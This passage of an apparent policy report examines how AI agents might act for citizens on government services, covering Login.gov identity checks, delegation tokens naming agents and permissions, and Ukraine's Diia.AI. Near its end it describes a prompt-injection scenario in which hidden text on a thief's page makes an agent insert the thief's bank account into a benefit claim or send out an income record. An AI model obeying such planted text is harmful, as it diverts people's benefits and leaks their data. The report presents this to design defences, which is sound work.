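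The judges weighed the public interest, counting the loss of consumer choice against the injunction and finding Amazon's evidence of security risks weak. A tax authority could probably show a more serious risk, since its accounts hold income records and control refunds. But a shopper turned away by Amazon can buy elsewhere, while the plumber can file only with HMRC, so HMRC has more reason than Amazon to offer agents safe access.

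## Login.gov: proving who is behind a filing

On 5 February 2015, Intuit stopped sending its customers' state tax returns to the states after noticing that people were using stolen personal details to file returns and claim the refunds. According to Fortune's *TurboTax maker Intuit resumes state tax filings after earlier halt* (2015), the company resumed late the next day with extra security and said the thieves had obtained the details from outside its own systems. Some Minnesota taxpayers had logged in to file and found that somebody had already filed in their names. The state stopped accepting returns from TurboTax but still accepted those from Intuit's software for professional preparers.

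A fraudulent return of this kind can have a matching name and Social Security number and correct arithmetic, with only the bank account belonging to the thief. An AI agent that prepared flawless returns would do the same for a thief.

Login.gov is the US federal government's service for checking who is using its websites. The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other agencies, launched it in 2017. Login.gov's *Program Roadmap* (2025) reports more than 100 million accounts, which people can use at 54 federal agencies and states. Login.gov would not have stopped the 2015 fraud, because the fraudulent returns reached the states through TurboTax.

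### How Login.gov checks an identity

Suppose a woman on disability benefits needs to report wages from a part-time job on the Social Security website, which uses Login.gov. She first creates an account with an email address, a passphrase and a second authentication method. At this point Login.gov has confirmed only that someone controls the email address.

Identity proofing begins when a citizen first visits a website that needs to know who she is. The federal standard, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), divides it into three steps. Resolution establishes which real person she claims to be among everyone with the same name. Validation checks that her documents are genuine and her details correct. Verification checks that she is the person those documents describe.

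*Identity Verification*, Cruz Cain's 2026 testimony to Congress for GAO, describes the checks in order. The woman photographs both sides of her driving licence and enters her Social Security number and phone number. LexisNexis, a data company, examines the image for tampering and checks that the details belong to one person. Another service compares the licence with the state's records, and LexisNexis then checks that the phone account is hers.

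A thief with a stolen licence could pass several of these checks, so some agencies also require a selfie, which software compares with the photograph on the licence. Users can instead take their licence and a barcode to a post office, where a clerk compares their face with the photograph.

During proofing, Login.gov also records how she types, moves the mouse and touches the screen, to detect automated or fraudulent activity. If an agent filled in these pages for her, it could make her look like a fraudster. Login.gov's *Rules of Use* allow it to share details of her attempt with the agency she was trying to reach, even if she never finished.

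She usually proves her identity only once. On later visits she enters her passphrase and uses her second method, such as a code from a text or an app, a saved backup code or a passkey. A passkey is a cryptographic key that her phone or computer stores and normally unlocks with her face, her fingerprint or a PIN. These sign-ins show that someone has the passphrase and second method the account holder registered, but Login.gov doesn't check her licence again. It sets its prices for agencies on the assumption that one proofing lasts five years.

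### Assurance levels

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the federal standard, SP 800-63, and published its fourth revision in July 2025. The standard has separate scales for identity proofing and sign-in, each from 1 to 3. The table draws on NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* and Temoshok and colleagues.

| Level | Identity proofing | Sign-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks a person's details against reliable records, to stop mass sign-ups and invented people. Suits a service that shows people their own details but pays no money without a further check | A password can be enough. Suits a service that shows no personal information |
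| 2 | Requires more evidence and a stricter match to the person. Suits a service where users can change the account that receives a payment | Requires two different factors, such as a password and a phone |
| 3 | Requires a session on site with trained staff, who record a face, fingerprint or other physical trait | Requires methods that a fake website cannot capture |

In the previous revision, level 1 meant no identity proofing, and GAO still uses that meaning in its reports on Login.gov. Independent assessors have certified Login.gov at level 2 under the previous revision. In December 2025 it was still working towards the new revision.

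Level 2 allows alternatives to face-matching software. A staff member can compare the face with the photograph, in person or by video, or the service can mail a code to an address it has confirmed with an official source. Temoshok and colleagues require the service to record which method it used and make that information available to agencies.

The standard has roles for helpers during identity proofing. A "process assistant" may translate or help with a disability, and an "applicant reference" may vouch for someone who lacks documents. Both must be people. NIST limits the word "person" to natural persons and does not explicitly cover software that uses an official interface on somebody's behalf. An agency could still plan for AI agents under the standard, because it has to assess the risks for each group of users separately. NIST's example separates citizens checking their tax returns from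 preparers who file for clients.

### What the White House requires of agencies

*Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026) requires federal agencies to offer Login.gov on every public website where individuals sign in for themselves. Russell Vought, who directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget, issued the memorandum, M-26-18, on 31 August. Agencies have one year for the most heavily used services and two years for the rest. An agency that can't comply must explain why, and its head must personally certify the explanation and share it with Congress.

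If a website also needs identity proofing, the agency must use Login.gov for it unless Login.gov doesn't meet the service's particular needs. Nextgov's *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites* reports that commercial services such as ID.me may continue alongside it. Agencies may keep these services for people whom Login.gov can't fully serve, or where switching would burden many existing users, but must phase out any other commercial services.

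The memorandum requires much less for people who act for someone else. It doesn't apply to websites used only by organizations or by individuals acting for another individual. Where a website serves both groups, the agency must offer Login.gov to people acting for themselves but can decide whether to offer it to representatives. Vought encourages agencies to include representatives but sets no deadline.

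Agencies have reason to treat representatives separately, because a daughter who manages her father's benefits has to prove both her own identity and her authority over his claim, and Login.gov's proofing establishes only her identity. But if an agency gives citizens a good way to sign in and gives their helpers none, the helpers will sign in as the citizens, as HMRC has found in Britain.

An AI agent falls outside both groups, since it is neither the citizen nor another individual acting for her. The memorandum does not mention agents, but it tells GSA to report by late February 2027 on verifiable digital credentials, which are signed electronic proofs of a fact such as a person's status as a veteran. Researchers have proposed similar credentials for agents.

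### Login.gov's ban on automated access

Login.gov doesn't allow an AI agent to sign in for an account holder. Its *Rules of Use* prohibit all automated access, including automated sign-in, account creation and form submission, because "Login.gov is for human interaction". A separate rule requires users to keep their sign-in details confidential, so they can't give their passphrase to an AI company either.

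The ban is narrower than HMRC's, which also stops software from using the pages behind the sign-in. Login.gov's rules cover only Login.gov. Once the woman has signed in, she returns to the Social Security website, which has its own terms. If those terms allowed it, she could sign in by hand and then let an agent fill in her wage report.

GSA may revoke a user's Login.gov access for breaking the rules, and one account works on websites at dozens of agencies. A woman who let an agent type her passphrase could in principle lose online access to her benefits and every other service she reaches through Login.gov, though she could still use another sign-in service where an agency offers one. The risk will grow as more agencies adopt Login.gov.

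### Impostors who pass and real people who fail

For years Login.gov did not meet level 2, and in 2023 GSA's inspector general found that officials had misled other agencies by claiming that it did. GAO's *Identity Verification* (2025) reports that Login.gov met the standard in October 2024, after it began matching selfies to identity documents. The IRS used ID.me because it needed level 2 before Login.gov could provide it.

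In May 2025, GSA disclosed in a contract notice that suspicious accounts had passed Login.gov's stronger level 2 check. According to Cruz Cain, GSA's anti-fraud team investigated all of them and found signs of fraud. Biometric Update's *Hacks cause Login.gov to advance digital ID verification through remote proofing* reports that the team expected the attempts to become much more sophisticated and that GSA decided to add a second layer of verification. Cruz Cain did not say how many accounts were involved, so outsiders cannot work out what share of impostors get through.

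The evidence is better on the opposite error, rejecting a real person. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, tested five commercial products with GSA. The 3,991 participants used their own phones to photograph an identity card and take a selfie for each product, in random order, and did not learn whether they had passed. The researchers reviewed the attempts by hand to exclude fraudulent ones, so nearly every remaining rejection was a mistake.

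The best of the five products wrongly rejected 10.5% of people. Three others wrongly rejected between 14% and 16%, and the worst wrongly rejected 53.1%.

The researchers also compared groups by race, skin tone, age and gender. One product rejected 15.8% of people overall, but more than 21.3% of Black participants and of those with the darkest skin. Another was unusually accurate for Asian American and Pacific Islander participants. No product showed a clear difference by age or gender.

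Fatima and colleagues call a product equitable if every group's rejection rate falls within a margin around the average. Some margins are wide. For a product with an average rejection rate of 14.3%, a group could have a rate of 22% and still count as treated equally. Three more products had rejection rates close to their upper limit for people with the darkest skin, and a larger sample might have shown a difference.

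The real rejection rates may be higher, because the study left out people who gave up partway, who were probably less comfortable with the technology. But a rejected applicant can often try again or go to a post office, so the share who end up with no account would be far below one in ten. The study did not measure how much fraud each product caught, so it can't show whether the stricter products were also safer.

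It also doesn't give Login.gov's own rate. Fatima and colleagues gave the products code names, though Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reported that GSA's privacy assessment for the study included LexisNexis, which Login.gov uses. Agencies have complained to GAO of high failure rates. The August memorandum requires them to report on Login.gov's performance on the busiest websites by the end of February 2028, and those reports could supply the missing rate if the White House publishes them.

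Some people can't begin the check because they lack an accepted identity document. About one American adult in ten has no valid driving licence or state identity card, according to the *Program Roadmap*. Login.gov has begun accepting passports, which helps because 94% of adults have either a passport or one of those cards. Post offices turn away about 1% of people who come to prove their identity, because their evidence is insufficient or invalid. Login.gov doesn't let anyone skip the standard process, though it was planning another route for people who can't complete it.

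An agent could help without using the account, by explaining which documents are accepted or finding the nearest of the more than 18,000 post offices that offer the check. It can't supply a missing licence, and a person who keeps failing the check may be tempted to borrow a relative's account.

### An agent at the sign-in page

Whatever the rules allow, the woman's agent could type her passphrase if she had shared it or saved it in her browser. Whether it could then finish signing in without her depends on which second step she chose. A code sent by text goes to her phone, but many people also see their messages on their laptop, where an agent might read them. Backup codes saved in a file are even easier for an agent to get. A passkey that asks for her face or fingerprint would normally stop the agent, but one that accepts a PIN might not if the agent knew the number.

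The selfie is harder for an agent to replace, because the software checks that a live person is in front of the camera. But the user takes it only during identity proofing, which may have been years before the filing.

After a user signs in, Login.gov sends the agency the details it requested, such as her name and date of birth. The agency's website then opens a session, a period during which the site treats every request from her browser as hers. NIST describes a session as a connection between pieces of software. Each click arrives the same way whether she or her agent makes it. The agency might suspect an agent from the speed of the clicks, but it could not be sure.

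The Department of Labor told GAO it had no real-time view of sign-ins to its applications, according to Biometric Update's *US congressional investigator specifies Login.gov's persistent technical issues*.

A session can also last long after the task she signed in for. For level 2 sign-ins, NIST recommends asking users to sign in again after at most 24 hours, or after an hour without activity. If she signed in at nine in the morning to report her wages, an agent that loaded a page every fifty minutes could keep the session open and still be acting in her name that evening.

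### Proof that she approved the filing

Suppose a benefit recipient's agent misreads her pay slip and reports her wages as $420 instead of $1,420. Social Security pays her too much and later asks for the money back. Its records show that she proved her identity at identity assurance level 2, signed in with a passkey at 9:02 and sent the report at 9:20. Each entry is accurate as far as the agency can tell, but none shows that she saw the figure.

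Strong identity checks may even hurt her in this dispute. If a thief had sent the report, she could argue that she never signed in. But she did sign in, and stronger proof of that will make it harder to convince an official that the number wasn't hers.

An agency could get better evidence by asking for approval at the moment of filing. It could send her phone a message stating the month and the wage figure, and ask her to confirm it with her passkey. An agent working on her laptop couldn't normally complete that step alone. The message has to include the figure because a passkey proves only that someone unlocked the phone. Vought has asked GSA to explore within a year how Login.gov could ask for more identity verification for riskier transactions, which gives GSA a chance to consider this approach.

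Even then, she might tap "confirm" without reading, as people do with legal terms. If the agency asked for confirmation at every step, she would tap more carelessly, and the agent would not save her much work. It would be better for the agency to ask only before steps where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as reporting income, changing a bank account or signing a declaration, and to let the agent read letters and check deadlines without her confirmation.

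The agency could also send her a copy of what it received. Temoshok and colleagues already require identity services to notify people at a confirmed address after proofing, which can alert someone who has been impersonated. A similar notice after each wage report would let her spot the missing $1,000 within days, before several months of overpayments built up.

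## Authenticated delegation: a credential that says whom an agent acts for

Once the cleaner has signed in to a benefits website, the agency sees every click as hers, even when an agent makes it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the agent its own credential. The agency could use it to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do.

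### How a calendar reads an airline booking

The proposal, published in January 2025, extends two standards that most internet users already rely on. One of them, OAuth 2.0, lets one online service use something that another holds. South and colleagues give the example of a calendar that shows a traveller's flights. The calendar sends her to the airline's website, where she signs in and gives it permission to read her itinerary. The airline then gives the calendar an access token, a string of characters that the calendar includes with each request. She never gives the calendar her airline password, and it can check for flight changes while she is offline. HMRC's arrangement for tax software works in much the same way.

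OpenID Connect adds a way to show who the user is. When a customer clicks "Sign in with Google" on a shop's website, Google acts as the OpenID provider, authenticates her and issues an ID token with details about her. The shop can verify the token with Google.

South and colleagues add a record of the grant itself, which the person signs and which names the AI agent.

### The three tokens

The user first signs in to an OpenID provider. She then registers her agent there, or the AI company does this automatically when she creates the agent. Finally, she signs a delegation token.

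| Token | Contents | Who issues it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ID token | Details about the person, as in an ordinary sign-in | The provider, which signs it | Under the provider's ordinary rules |
| Agent ID token | An identifier for the agent and, optionally, its documentation, abilities, limitations and links to other AI systems | The provider, after registration. The agent's owner keeps its secret keys | When the provider removes the agent's registration |
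| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, and what the agent may do. It can also contain a summary of the task and an address for logs | The user, who signs it | At its expiry time, or earlier if she revokes it |

The references can be hashes, short fingerprints that change if anything in the original changes, so nobody can attach the cleaner's grant to a different agent. An agency that trusts the provider checks that all three tokens are genuine and belong together. The delegation token can also include an address where the agency can check whether the user has revoked it.

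The optional details about an agent's limitations could prevent some mistakes. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that can read text but can't process video. A hospital portal gives it a patient's full record, including a specialist's video assessment, and the agent suggests a diagnosis from the text alone. If the agent's credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have sent the video to a person to watch.

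Most people don't keep a signing key, so the user's phone or the provider would have to sign for her when she tells it to. In an appendix to the proposal, the provider issues the delegation token.

An agency would also have to decide which providers to trust. An AI company could be one, but it may know only that a user controls an email address. Login.gov would be a better candidate in the US because it also verifies users' identities. Tokens could comply with Login.gov's ban on automated sign-in, since the citizen would sign in by hand and the agent would present its token directly to the agency.

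### Limits on named resources

If the cleaner only tells her agent not to submit anything, the agent might misunderstand, or text it reads later might override her instruction. The agency also wouldn't know about the instruction, so it couldn't help enforce it.

South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "prepare a benefit claim", from limits on resources, such as a particular record or form. They argue that a delegation should rest on structured permissions over resources. An agency can list its records and what someone may do with each. Conventional software can then check every request against the list and always give the same answer to the same request. Even if somebody tricks the agent, it can't open a record the list doesn't allow it to open.

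Such lists can be long, and each agency would need its own. They also don't suit open-ended tasks like "Find out what I'm entitled to", which could involve steps that are hard to list in advance. A benefit form is easier because it has fixed fields, and the agency's software can reject entries that don't fit them.

Few people would want to write a list of permissions, so the proposal lets users describe in plain language what the agent may do. A language model turns the description into structured rules, which the user corrects and approves. In one example, a user lets an agent work in a project's folders but not in financial ones, and the model lists which folders are allowed and which are off limits. South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss subtle errors in the translation, especially in long lists.

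### Approval fatigue

An agent can also stop and ask the user when an action is neither clearly allowed nor clearly forbidden. This works only if it doesn't ask too often, because people start approving requests without reading them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, compares the problem with an attack on two-step sign-in in which the attacker keeps sending approval requests until the victim taps "yes" to make them stop.

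The sign-in standards also add interruptions, because people would have to sign in and give consent separately for each agency. A household that wanted help with food assistance, Medicaid and taxes might have to do this three times before the agent did anything useful.

South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an October paper for the OpenID Foundation, expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as agents spread. The paper suggests letting users set limits in advance, approving routine actions automatically, and sending a message to the user's phone when an agent tries something unusual. The user can answer later while the agent gets on with other work. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November survey of research, suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold and grouping related operations into one request.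 The cleaner could approve the upload of all her pay slips in one request and the submission in another.

### A draft claim until Friday

Suppose the cleaner's state holds a record of her wages and accepts delegation tokens. On Monday she signs in and tells her agent to look at her income record and prepare a food-assistance claim by Friday, but not to send it. A model turns this into a list of permissions, which she approves on her phone. In words, the delegation token contains:

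- **Person:** the cleaner, by reference to the ID token from Monday's sign-in.
- **Agent:** one particular assistant, by reference to its agent ID token.
- **Where it is valid:** the state's benefits service only.
- **Allowed:** read her income record, and create and change one draft claim.
- **Not allowed:** submit the claim, or do anything else that isn't on the list.
- **End:** Friday at 5 p.m., or earlier if she revokes it, with an address where the agency can check.
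- **Signature:** the cleaner's.

The agent presents the tokens with every request. It should also prove that it holds the secret key registered to it. Otherwise, anyone who obtained a copy of the tokens could use them, as NIST warns about ordinary access tokens.

Each time, the agency's software checks that a provider it trusts issued the cleaner's ID token and that the agent is the one she named. It also checks that she signed the delegation, that the delegation is still in force, and that the list includes what the agent is asking to do.

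| Day | The agent's request | The agency's response |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Read the income record | Allowed |
| Tuesday | Save a draft claim | Allowed |
| Wednesday | Read her medical records | Refused, because they are not on the list |
| Thursday | Submit the draft | Refused. The tokens are genuine and current, but she did not grant permission to submit |
| Saturday | Change the draft | Refused, because the delegation expired on Friday |

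On Thursday the agency can log the attempt and reply that the cleaner must submit the claim herself. She then signs in, reads the draft, attests that it is true and sends it. The agency's check works the same way whether the agent forgot her instruction or decided that submitting would be helpful.

The refusal depends on how the agency has built its system. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent email a summary to one person, while the system issues a credential for sending any email. The mail service checks the credential correctly and still lets the agent write to somebody else. Similarly, if the benefits service had a single "edit claims" permission that covered both saving and submitting, it could not enforce the cleaner's limit.

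The agent must also have no way to reach the agency without the credential. If a citizen stays logged in to the benefits website on the laptop where the agent runs, the agent could press the submit button there, and the agency would think the citizen had pressed it.

The cleaner can revoke the grant on Wednesday, and the agency will refuse everything after that. But the agent read the income record on Monday, and revoking the grant won't erase what it or its maker kept. If an agent had permission to submit and the connection failed just as it sent the claim, revoking the grant would block a second attempt but wouldn't show whether the first had arrived. Zhou and Zhang recommend checking with the service what happened before trying again. They also point out that an agent may reword its second attempt, so the service doesn't recognise it as a duplicate.

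### Impersonation and delegation

If the cleaner's agent used her sign-in, the agency's log would show only that she read her income record at 10:02 on Monday. South recommends an access token that names both parties in separate fields. The "sub" (subject) field identifies the person who delegated authority, and the "act" (actor) field identifies the agent. The log would then show that this particular agent read the record on the cleaner's behalf.

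Errors would be easier to correct if each claim named the agent and its version as well as the citizen, because an agency could then find the claims from a faulty version in its own records. By contrast, Minnesota relied on Intuit in 2013 for lists of the tax returns that some of the TurboTax faults had affected.

The token might also help determine whether the cleaner is bound by what the agent did. Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be responsible for a representative's act if others reasonably believed that the representative had permission. South and colleagues consider it uncertain how this doctrine will apply to AI agents. When an agent uses the cleaner's sign-in, the agency can reasonably believe she approved. A token that didn't give the agent permission to submit a claim would be good evidence that she hadn't, though she would find it harder to disown a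 wrong claim if the token did give that permission.

Agents can also pass work to other agents. The cleaner's agent might send her pay slips to another company's agent that specialises in reading documents. Each grant in the chain should be narrower than the last, so the second agent might get access to the pay slips but not to the claim. Some token formats let an agent narrow a grant without contacting whoever issued it. But if the cleaner later revokes the original grant, the revocation may not reach every agent down the chain. South therefore suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a grant as well as how long it lasts.

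None of this affects an agent that works through an ordinary browser session, because it bypasses the interfaces where an agency would check tokens. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, would have such agents sign their web requests so a website could identify the company running them. An agency could then treat a known company's agents differently from anonymous bots, but the signature wouldn't show which citizen had authorized the visit. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, industry coalitions have told NIST that existing bot-detection systems mainly block automation and don't confirm that a person has delegated authority.

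### What agencies accept today

No agency appears to accept a delegation token from a consumer AI agent yet. HMRC's tokens come closest, since they record a taxpayer's consent for a particular piece of software, but they don't show whether an AI agent used that software on the taxpayer's behalf.

In the US, NIST began work on the subject in February 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action, how to tie its identity to a human's, and how to limit the harm from malicious instructions. They are considering standards including OAuth and OpenID Connect.

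But the project will start with agents that organizations use internally. Booth and colleagues leave "external agents from untrusted sources" out of the first phase, and the cleaner's agent is external to a benefits agency. They may cover individuals' agents later.

The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a talk on 10 November. It describes a demonstration project as planned. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of the NIST centre responsible, still calls the project "potential" and invites comments. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the name the page uses for AI.)

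NIST writes in its blog post that consumer agents are harder to deal with because an organization has little control over the identity of an agent that someone else runs, and may not be able to tell it from a person. FIDO, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user, but this work is at an early stage. NIST thinks people will keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy.

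ATARC's *Securing the Agentic State* (2026), a working group's guide to agents inside federal agencies, questions whether OAuth is a good foundation, arguing that its permissions are too broad and that its logs don't separate an agent's actions from a person's. These are fair criticisms of how many organizations use OAuth. But NIST points to an extension for detailed permissions, called Rich Authorization Requests, and a token that names both the person and the agent would let logs separate their actions. It is harder to persuade agencies to build services that use the extension and these tokens.

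### Approval for one exact transaction

A delegation token permits a type of action, such as submitting a claim, but does not specify the figures in it. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter protocol in *Provable Authority*. They are executives at ChainIT, which offers the protocol, and they designed it for payments rather than government filings.

Under this protocol, an AI agent can only propose a payment. Software with fixed rules checks whether the agent has authority, whether the payment is within its limits, and whether a person must approve it. If the payment passes these checks, the software issues a credential that works once, for that payment only, and expires within seconds or minutes. The protocol computes a fingerprint from details such as the payer, payee and amount. If the agent changes any of them, the fingerprint no longer matches and the payment fails.

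The agent can make routine payments without asking anyone. If the payee is new or the amount is unusually large, a person with authority over that payment must approve the exact transaction. Blackburn and colleagues argue that asking for confirmation every time would make delegation meaningless.

A benefits agency could adapt this for filings, so that it would reject a wage report if the agent changed the figure after the cleaner approved it. But if the agent misread the figure and she approved it, the credential would match and the agency would accept the wrong figure.

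### Tricking an agent that has a valid token

A valid delegation token therefore doesn't show that the facts in a filing are true or that the cleaner understood what she signed. The agency should at least write the approval screen itself, because an agent that has misunderstood her request could also describe the permissions wrongly.

A token also can't show that the agent wasn't misled. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts text on a web page or in a document, and an AI agent mistakes that text for an instruction. ATARC compares this to phishing, except that the agent reads and obeys at machine speed.

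Suppose the cleaner's agent looks for advice on filling in the claim and finds a page made by a thief. In hidden text on the page, the thief tells agents to enter his account number in the bank details box, claiming that the state "now requires it". The agent adds the number to the draft. Its tokens are valid and it has permission to change the draft, so the agency sees nothing wrong. If the cleaner overlooks the number when she reviews the claim, her benefits go to the thief.

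Structured permissions can prevent this theft if the agency lists fields separately. The cleaner could let the agent fill in everything except the bank details, which she would enter herself. The agency would then reject the thief's account number, just as it rejected the submission on Thursday. A single permission for the whole draft would be simpler for her to approve but would protect her less.

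The agency has less control over information once the agent has read it. The thief could instead use the page to tell the agent to send the cleaner's income record to another website. The cleaner did let the agent read the record, and the agency has no part in that transfer, so it can't check or refuse it. Only the agent's maker, or software on the cleaner's own device, could stop the transfer.

Zhou and Zhang argue that a system should keep track of where information came from and what each source may influence. For example, a help page may explain what a question means, but only the cleaner may give permission to send her record elsewhere. They describe a system called CaMeL that plans an agent's actions separately from processing the documents it reads, and checks where each value came from before the agent uses a tool. CaMeL could block the transfer of the income record, but it wouldn't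 stop the agent from relying on a false statement about the benefit rules.

### Privacy

In OpenID Connect, an identity provider handles every sign-in, so it can learn which services a person's agent contacts and when. South and colleagues warn that this allows extensive profiling. Even a list of agencies can be sensitive, because contact with a disability programme and a food-assistance programme suggests that someone is ill and short of money. The optional summary of the agent's task could reveal more, and an agency rarely needs it to check permissions.

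As a safeguard, the provider could identify the person by a different code at each service, so that services can't combine their records by matching codes. This would do little to protect the cleaner, since her benefits agency and the tax authority already have her Social Security number.

Verifiable credentials would help more, because the person keeps them herself and shows a service only the facts it needs. The service can check the issuer's signature without telling the issuer where she used the credential. South and colleagues consider this more private, but OpenID Connect already has well-tested ways to renew and revoke tokens. They expect many systems to combine the two.

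A more private system can make errors harder to trace. South notes that the records an auditor needs to follow an agent's actions would also let someone track its user across services. For a benefit claim, the agency must know who the claimant is and should know which agent helped her. The provider doesn't need to know which agencies she deals with, so agencies could reduce this tracking without losing the evidence they need to correct a claim.

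### People without a digital identity or legal capacity

A delegation token refers to the user's ID token, so a person who can't get an ID token can't delegate. South and colleagues allow weaker links to a user's identity, such as an email account. That may be enough for an agent that manages a calendar, but an agency that pays benefits needs to know who its claimants are. GSA's study found that identity checks wrongly reject some real people. If agencies accepted agents only with tokens, many of the people who most need help with a form couldn't authorize an agent.

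Agencies could also let claimants grant authority in person, with a caseworker checking their papers and creating a token for one claim. Indiana's Medicaid programme already accepts spoken permission for a human helper that lasts for a single phone call. A state could offer something similar for an agent that only needs to check a claim's status.

Some claimants, such as children or adults under guardianship, may have a digital identity but be legally unable to grant authority. A guardian would have to sign the delegation token for them. The agency would then need to identify the guardian, the agent and the claimant, but the three proposed tokens identify only the guardian and the agent. The agency would also need proof, such as a court order, that the guardian may act for this claimant.

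The ChainIT protocol supports this kind of proof by keeping a record of who may act for an organization, in what role, for what purpose and until when. Any authority granted to an agent must be narrower than the authority in that record. Blackburn and colleagues had company officers in mind, but a court or benefits agency could keep similar records for guardians.

Capacity can also change after someone signs. A man with early dementia may understand a grant in January but not in June, when his token is still valid. A short expiry period limits the risk, but he then has to keep renewing the grant, which will become harder for him. An agency could let him name a relative in advance to review the agent's work and confirm each renewal.

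## Diia.AI: an agent run by the state

Ukraine's government has built its own AI agent, Diia.AI, while researchers design credentials for agents that citizens choose. The agent is part of Diia, the government's website and mobile app for online services, which has 23 million users according to *A global case study from Google* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2026). The government launched Diia.AI on the website on 1 September 2025 (Kyrychenko, *New Diia.AI tool brings artificial intelligence help to Ukraine's e-government portal*, 2025) and in the app on 14 May 2026.

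### From a chat message to an income certificate

A Ukrainian nurse who needs proof of her income for a bank loan can sign in to the Diia website, open the assistant and type "I need an income certificate". UNN's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine* lists signing in before opening the chat, so her identity is established before she asks for anything.

*Diia.AI*, an article Fedorov wrote as the minister in charge, outlines what happens next. A filter checks her message and blocks harmful or suspicious content. A language model, Google's Gemini, then interprets her request. The model runs partly in Google's cloud, but Diia keeps data from state registers away from it, and the ministry adds that a gateway passes only anonymised information to the model. When the certificate is ready, it appears in her Diia account and she gets an email.

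The certificate shows the income she was paid and the tax withheld, as recorded in a state register. According to the State Tax Service of Ukraine's *Від свідоцтва до довідки про доходи*, the certificate carries a qualified electronic seal, a digital stamp that lets the bank check where the document came from.

If this description is accurate, the model never handles the figures. It could misinterpret the nurse's request, but it couldn't invent her salary the way the agents in Propel's test invented an answer about a Social Security number. A wrong figure would have to come from the register, perhaps because her employer had reported too little, and Diia.AI would then deliver it within minutes under an official seal.

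Diia.AI used Gemini 2.0 Flash in October 2025, according to the ministry's *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development* (2025). The ministry's 2026 announcements give no version number. The ministry is also developing a Ukrainian language model, Siaivo, with the phone company Kyivstar, and has cited national security and data protection as reasons for building AI in Ukraine.

### What Diia.AI completes and what it explains

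The table combines Fedorov's article, the ministry's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) and *Just say your request* (2026), and Dovhaniuk's *“Diia” launched its own AI agent in the application*.

| What the user wants | What Diia.AI does | Where |
|---|---|---|
| An income certificate | Issues it | Website |
| Proof of residence for an adult or child | Produces a document to download in the chat | App |
| To pay a traffic fine | Sends the amount, date and details of the violation, offers payment and returns a receipt | App |
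| To check an insurance record or the details of a sole proprietorship | Looks them up | Website |
| Help with repairs to a damaged home | Explains how to submit photographs and apply to a commission | Website |
| Social payments, or to open a business | Explains the steps | App |

In every task that Diia.AI completes, the state either provides a record it already holds or collects money. The user doesn't have to state new facts or declare that they are true, and no official has to judge the case. A claim like the American cleaner's would belong in the bottom two rows, where Diia.AI gives directions and the applicant does the work.

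The ministry has expanded the list of services more slowly than it first suggested. At the launch, it promised five more "in the near future", according to *AI assistant launched on Diia portal*. By July 2026 it had added five, if the two kinds of residence document and the two look-ups are counted separately. The ministry's *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* reports that 20 services account for 70% of requests on Diia, so a fairly short list could still cover most demand. Website users can now speak to the assistant as well as type, and the ministry plans to add voice to the app by the end of 2026.

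### Use and errors

In its first two weeks, Diia.AI received 64,000 messages from 20,000 people. On the day of release, a quarter of all requests for income certificates came through the chat. But most people seem to have been asking questions or trying it out. Digital State UA's *World’s first national AI assistant?* gives an early count of more than 35,000 users and just over 1,000 documents.

The ministry reported that the assistant in the app had 3 million users in its first month, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026). The website's assistant had reached 350,000 since the previous autumn. The ministry does not seem to have published how many of the 3 million obtained a document or paid a fine.

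Diia.AI appears to have no published error rate either. The nearest figure is for a different tool, the AI consultant on Diia's support desk. RazomUA's *Diia's AI processed over 1 million requests* reports that the consultant handles about 90% of requests without a human operator. That measures how much work the consultant saves, so a wrong answer would count towards the 90% as long as the person left without being passed to an operator.

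In May 2026 the ministry still described Diia.AI as an open beta (a public test version). Users can rate each answer, and the team uses the ratings to improve the system. Users will notice a confusing answer more easily than a wrong one, because they usually ask about rules they don't know.

### Bürokratt and the GOV.UK agent

Estonia began earlier with Bürokratt, a network of chatbots on public bodies' websites that went live in 2022. The chatbots answer questions and can pass people to an official. Estonia's larger plan was to let people use public services across agencies in one conversation, and by voice. When Diia.AI opened, the Ukrainian ministry claimed that assistants in Estonia, Singapore and Great Britain did not yet provide services within the chat. The ministry was advertising its own product, but its description fits what Bürokratt mainly did.

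The UK's agent for GOV.UK, the government's main website, started later. In January 2026 the government and Anthropic announced that they would build and pilot it, starting with help for job seekers. Before that, GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from the site's guidance, had been open to the public only in trials. No figures for services completed by the agent appear to be public.

Ukraine's Diia.AI has modest capabilities, but millions of people can use it. Government AI projects often stay small. AI is in use somewhere in 35 of 36 OECD governments, but the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) finds that weak measurement of results has contributed to "a proliferation of pilots with little potential to scale".

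### How well outside agents reach public services

People can also use a private company's agent on a government website. *RADAR*, a World Bank study (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), compared 166 countries on whether AI can describe public services and whether an agent can reach them.

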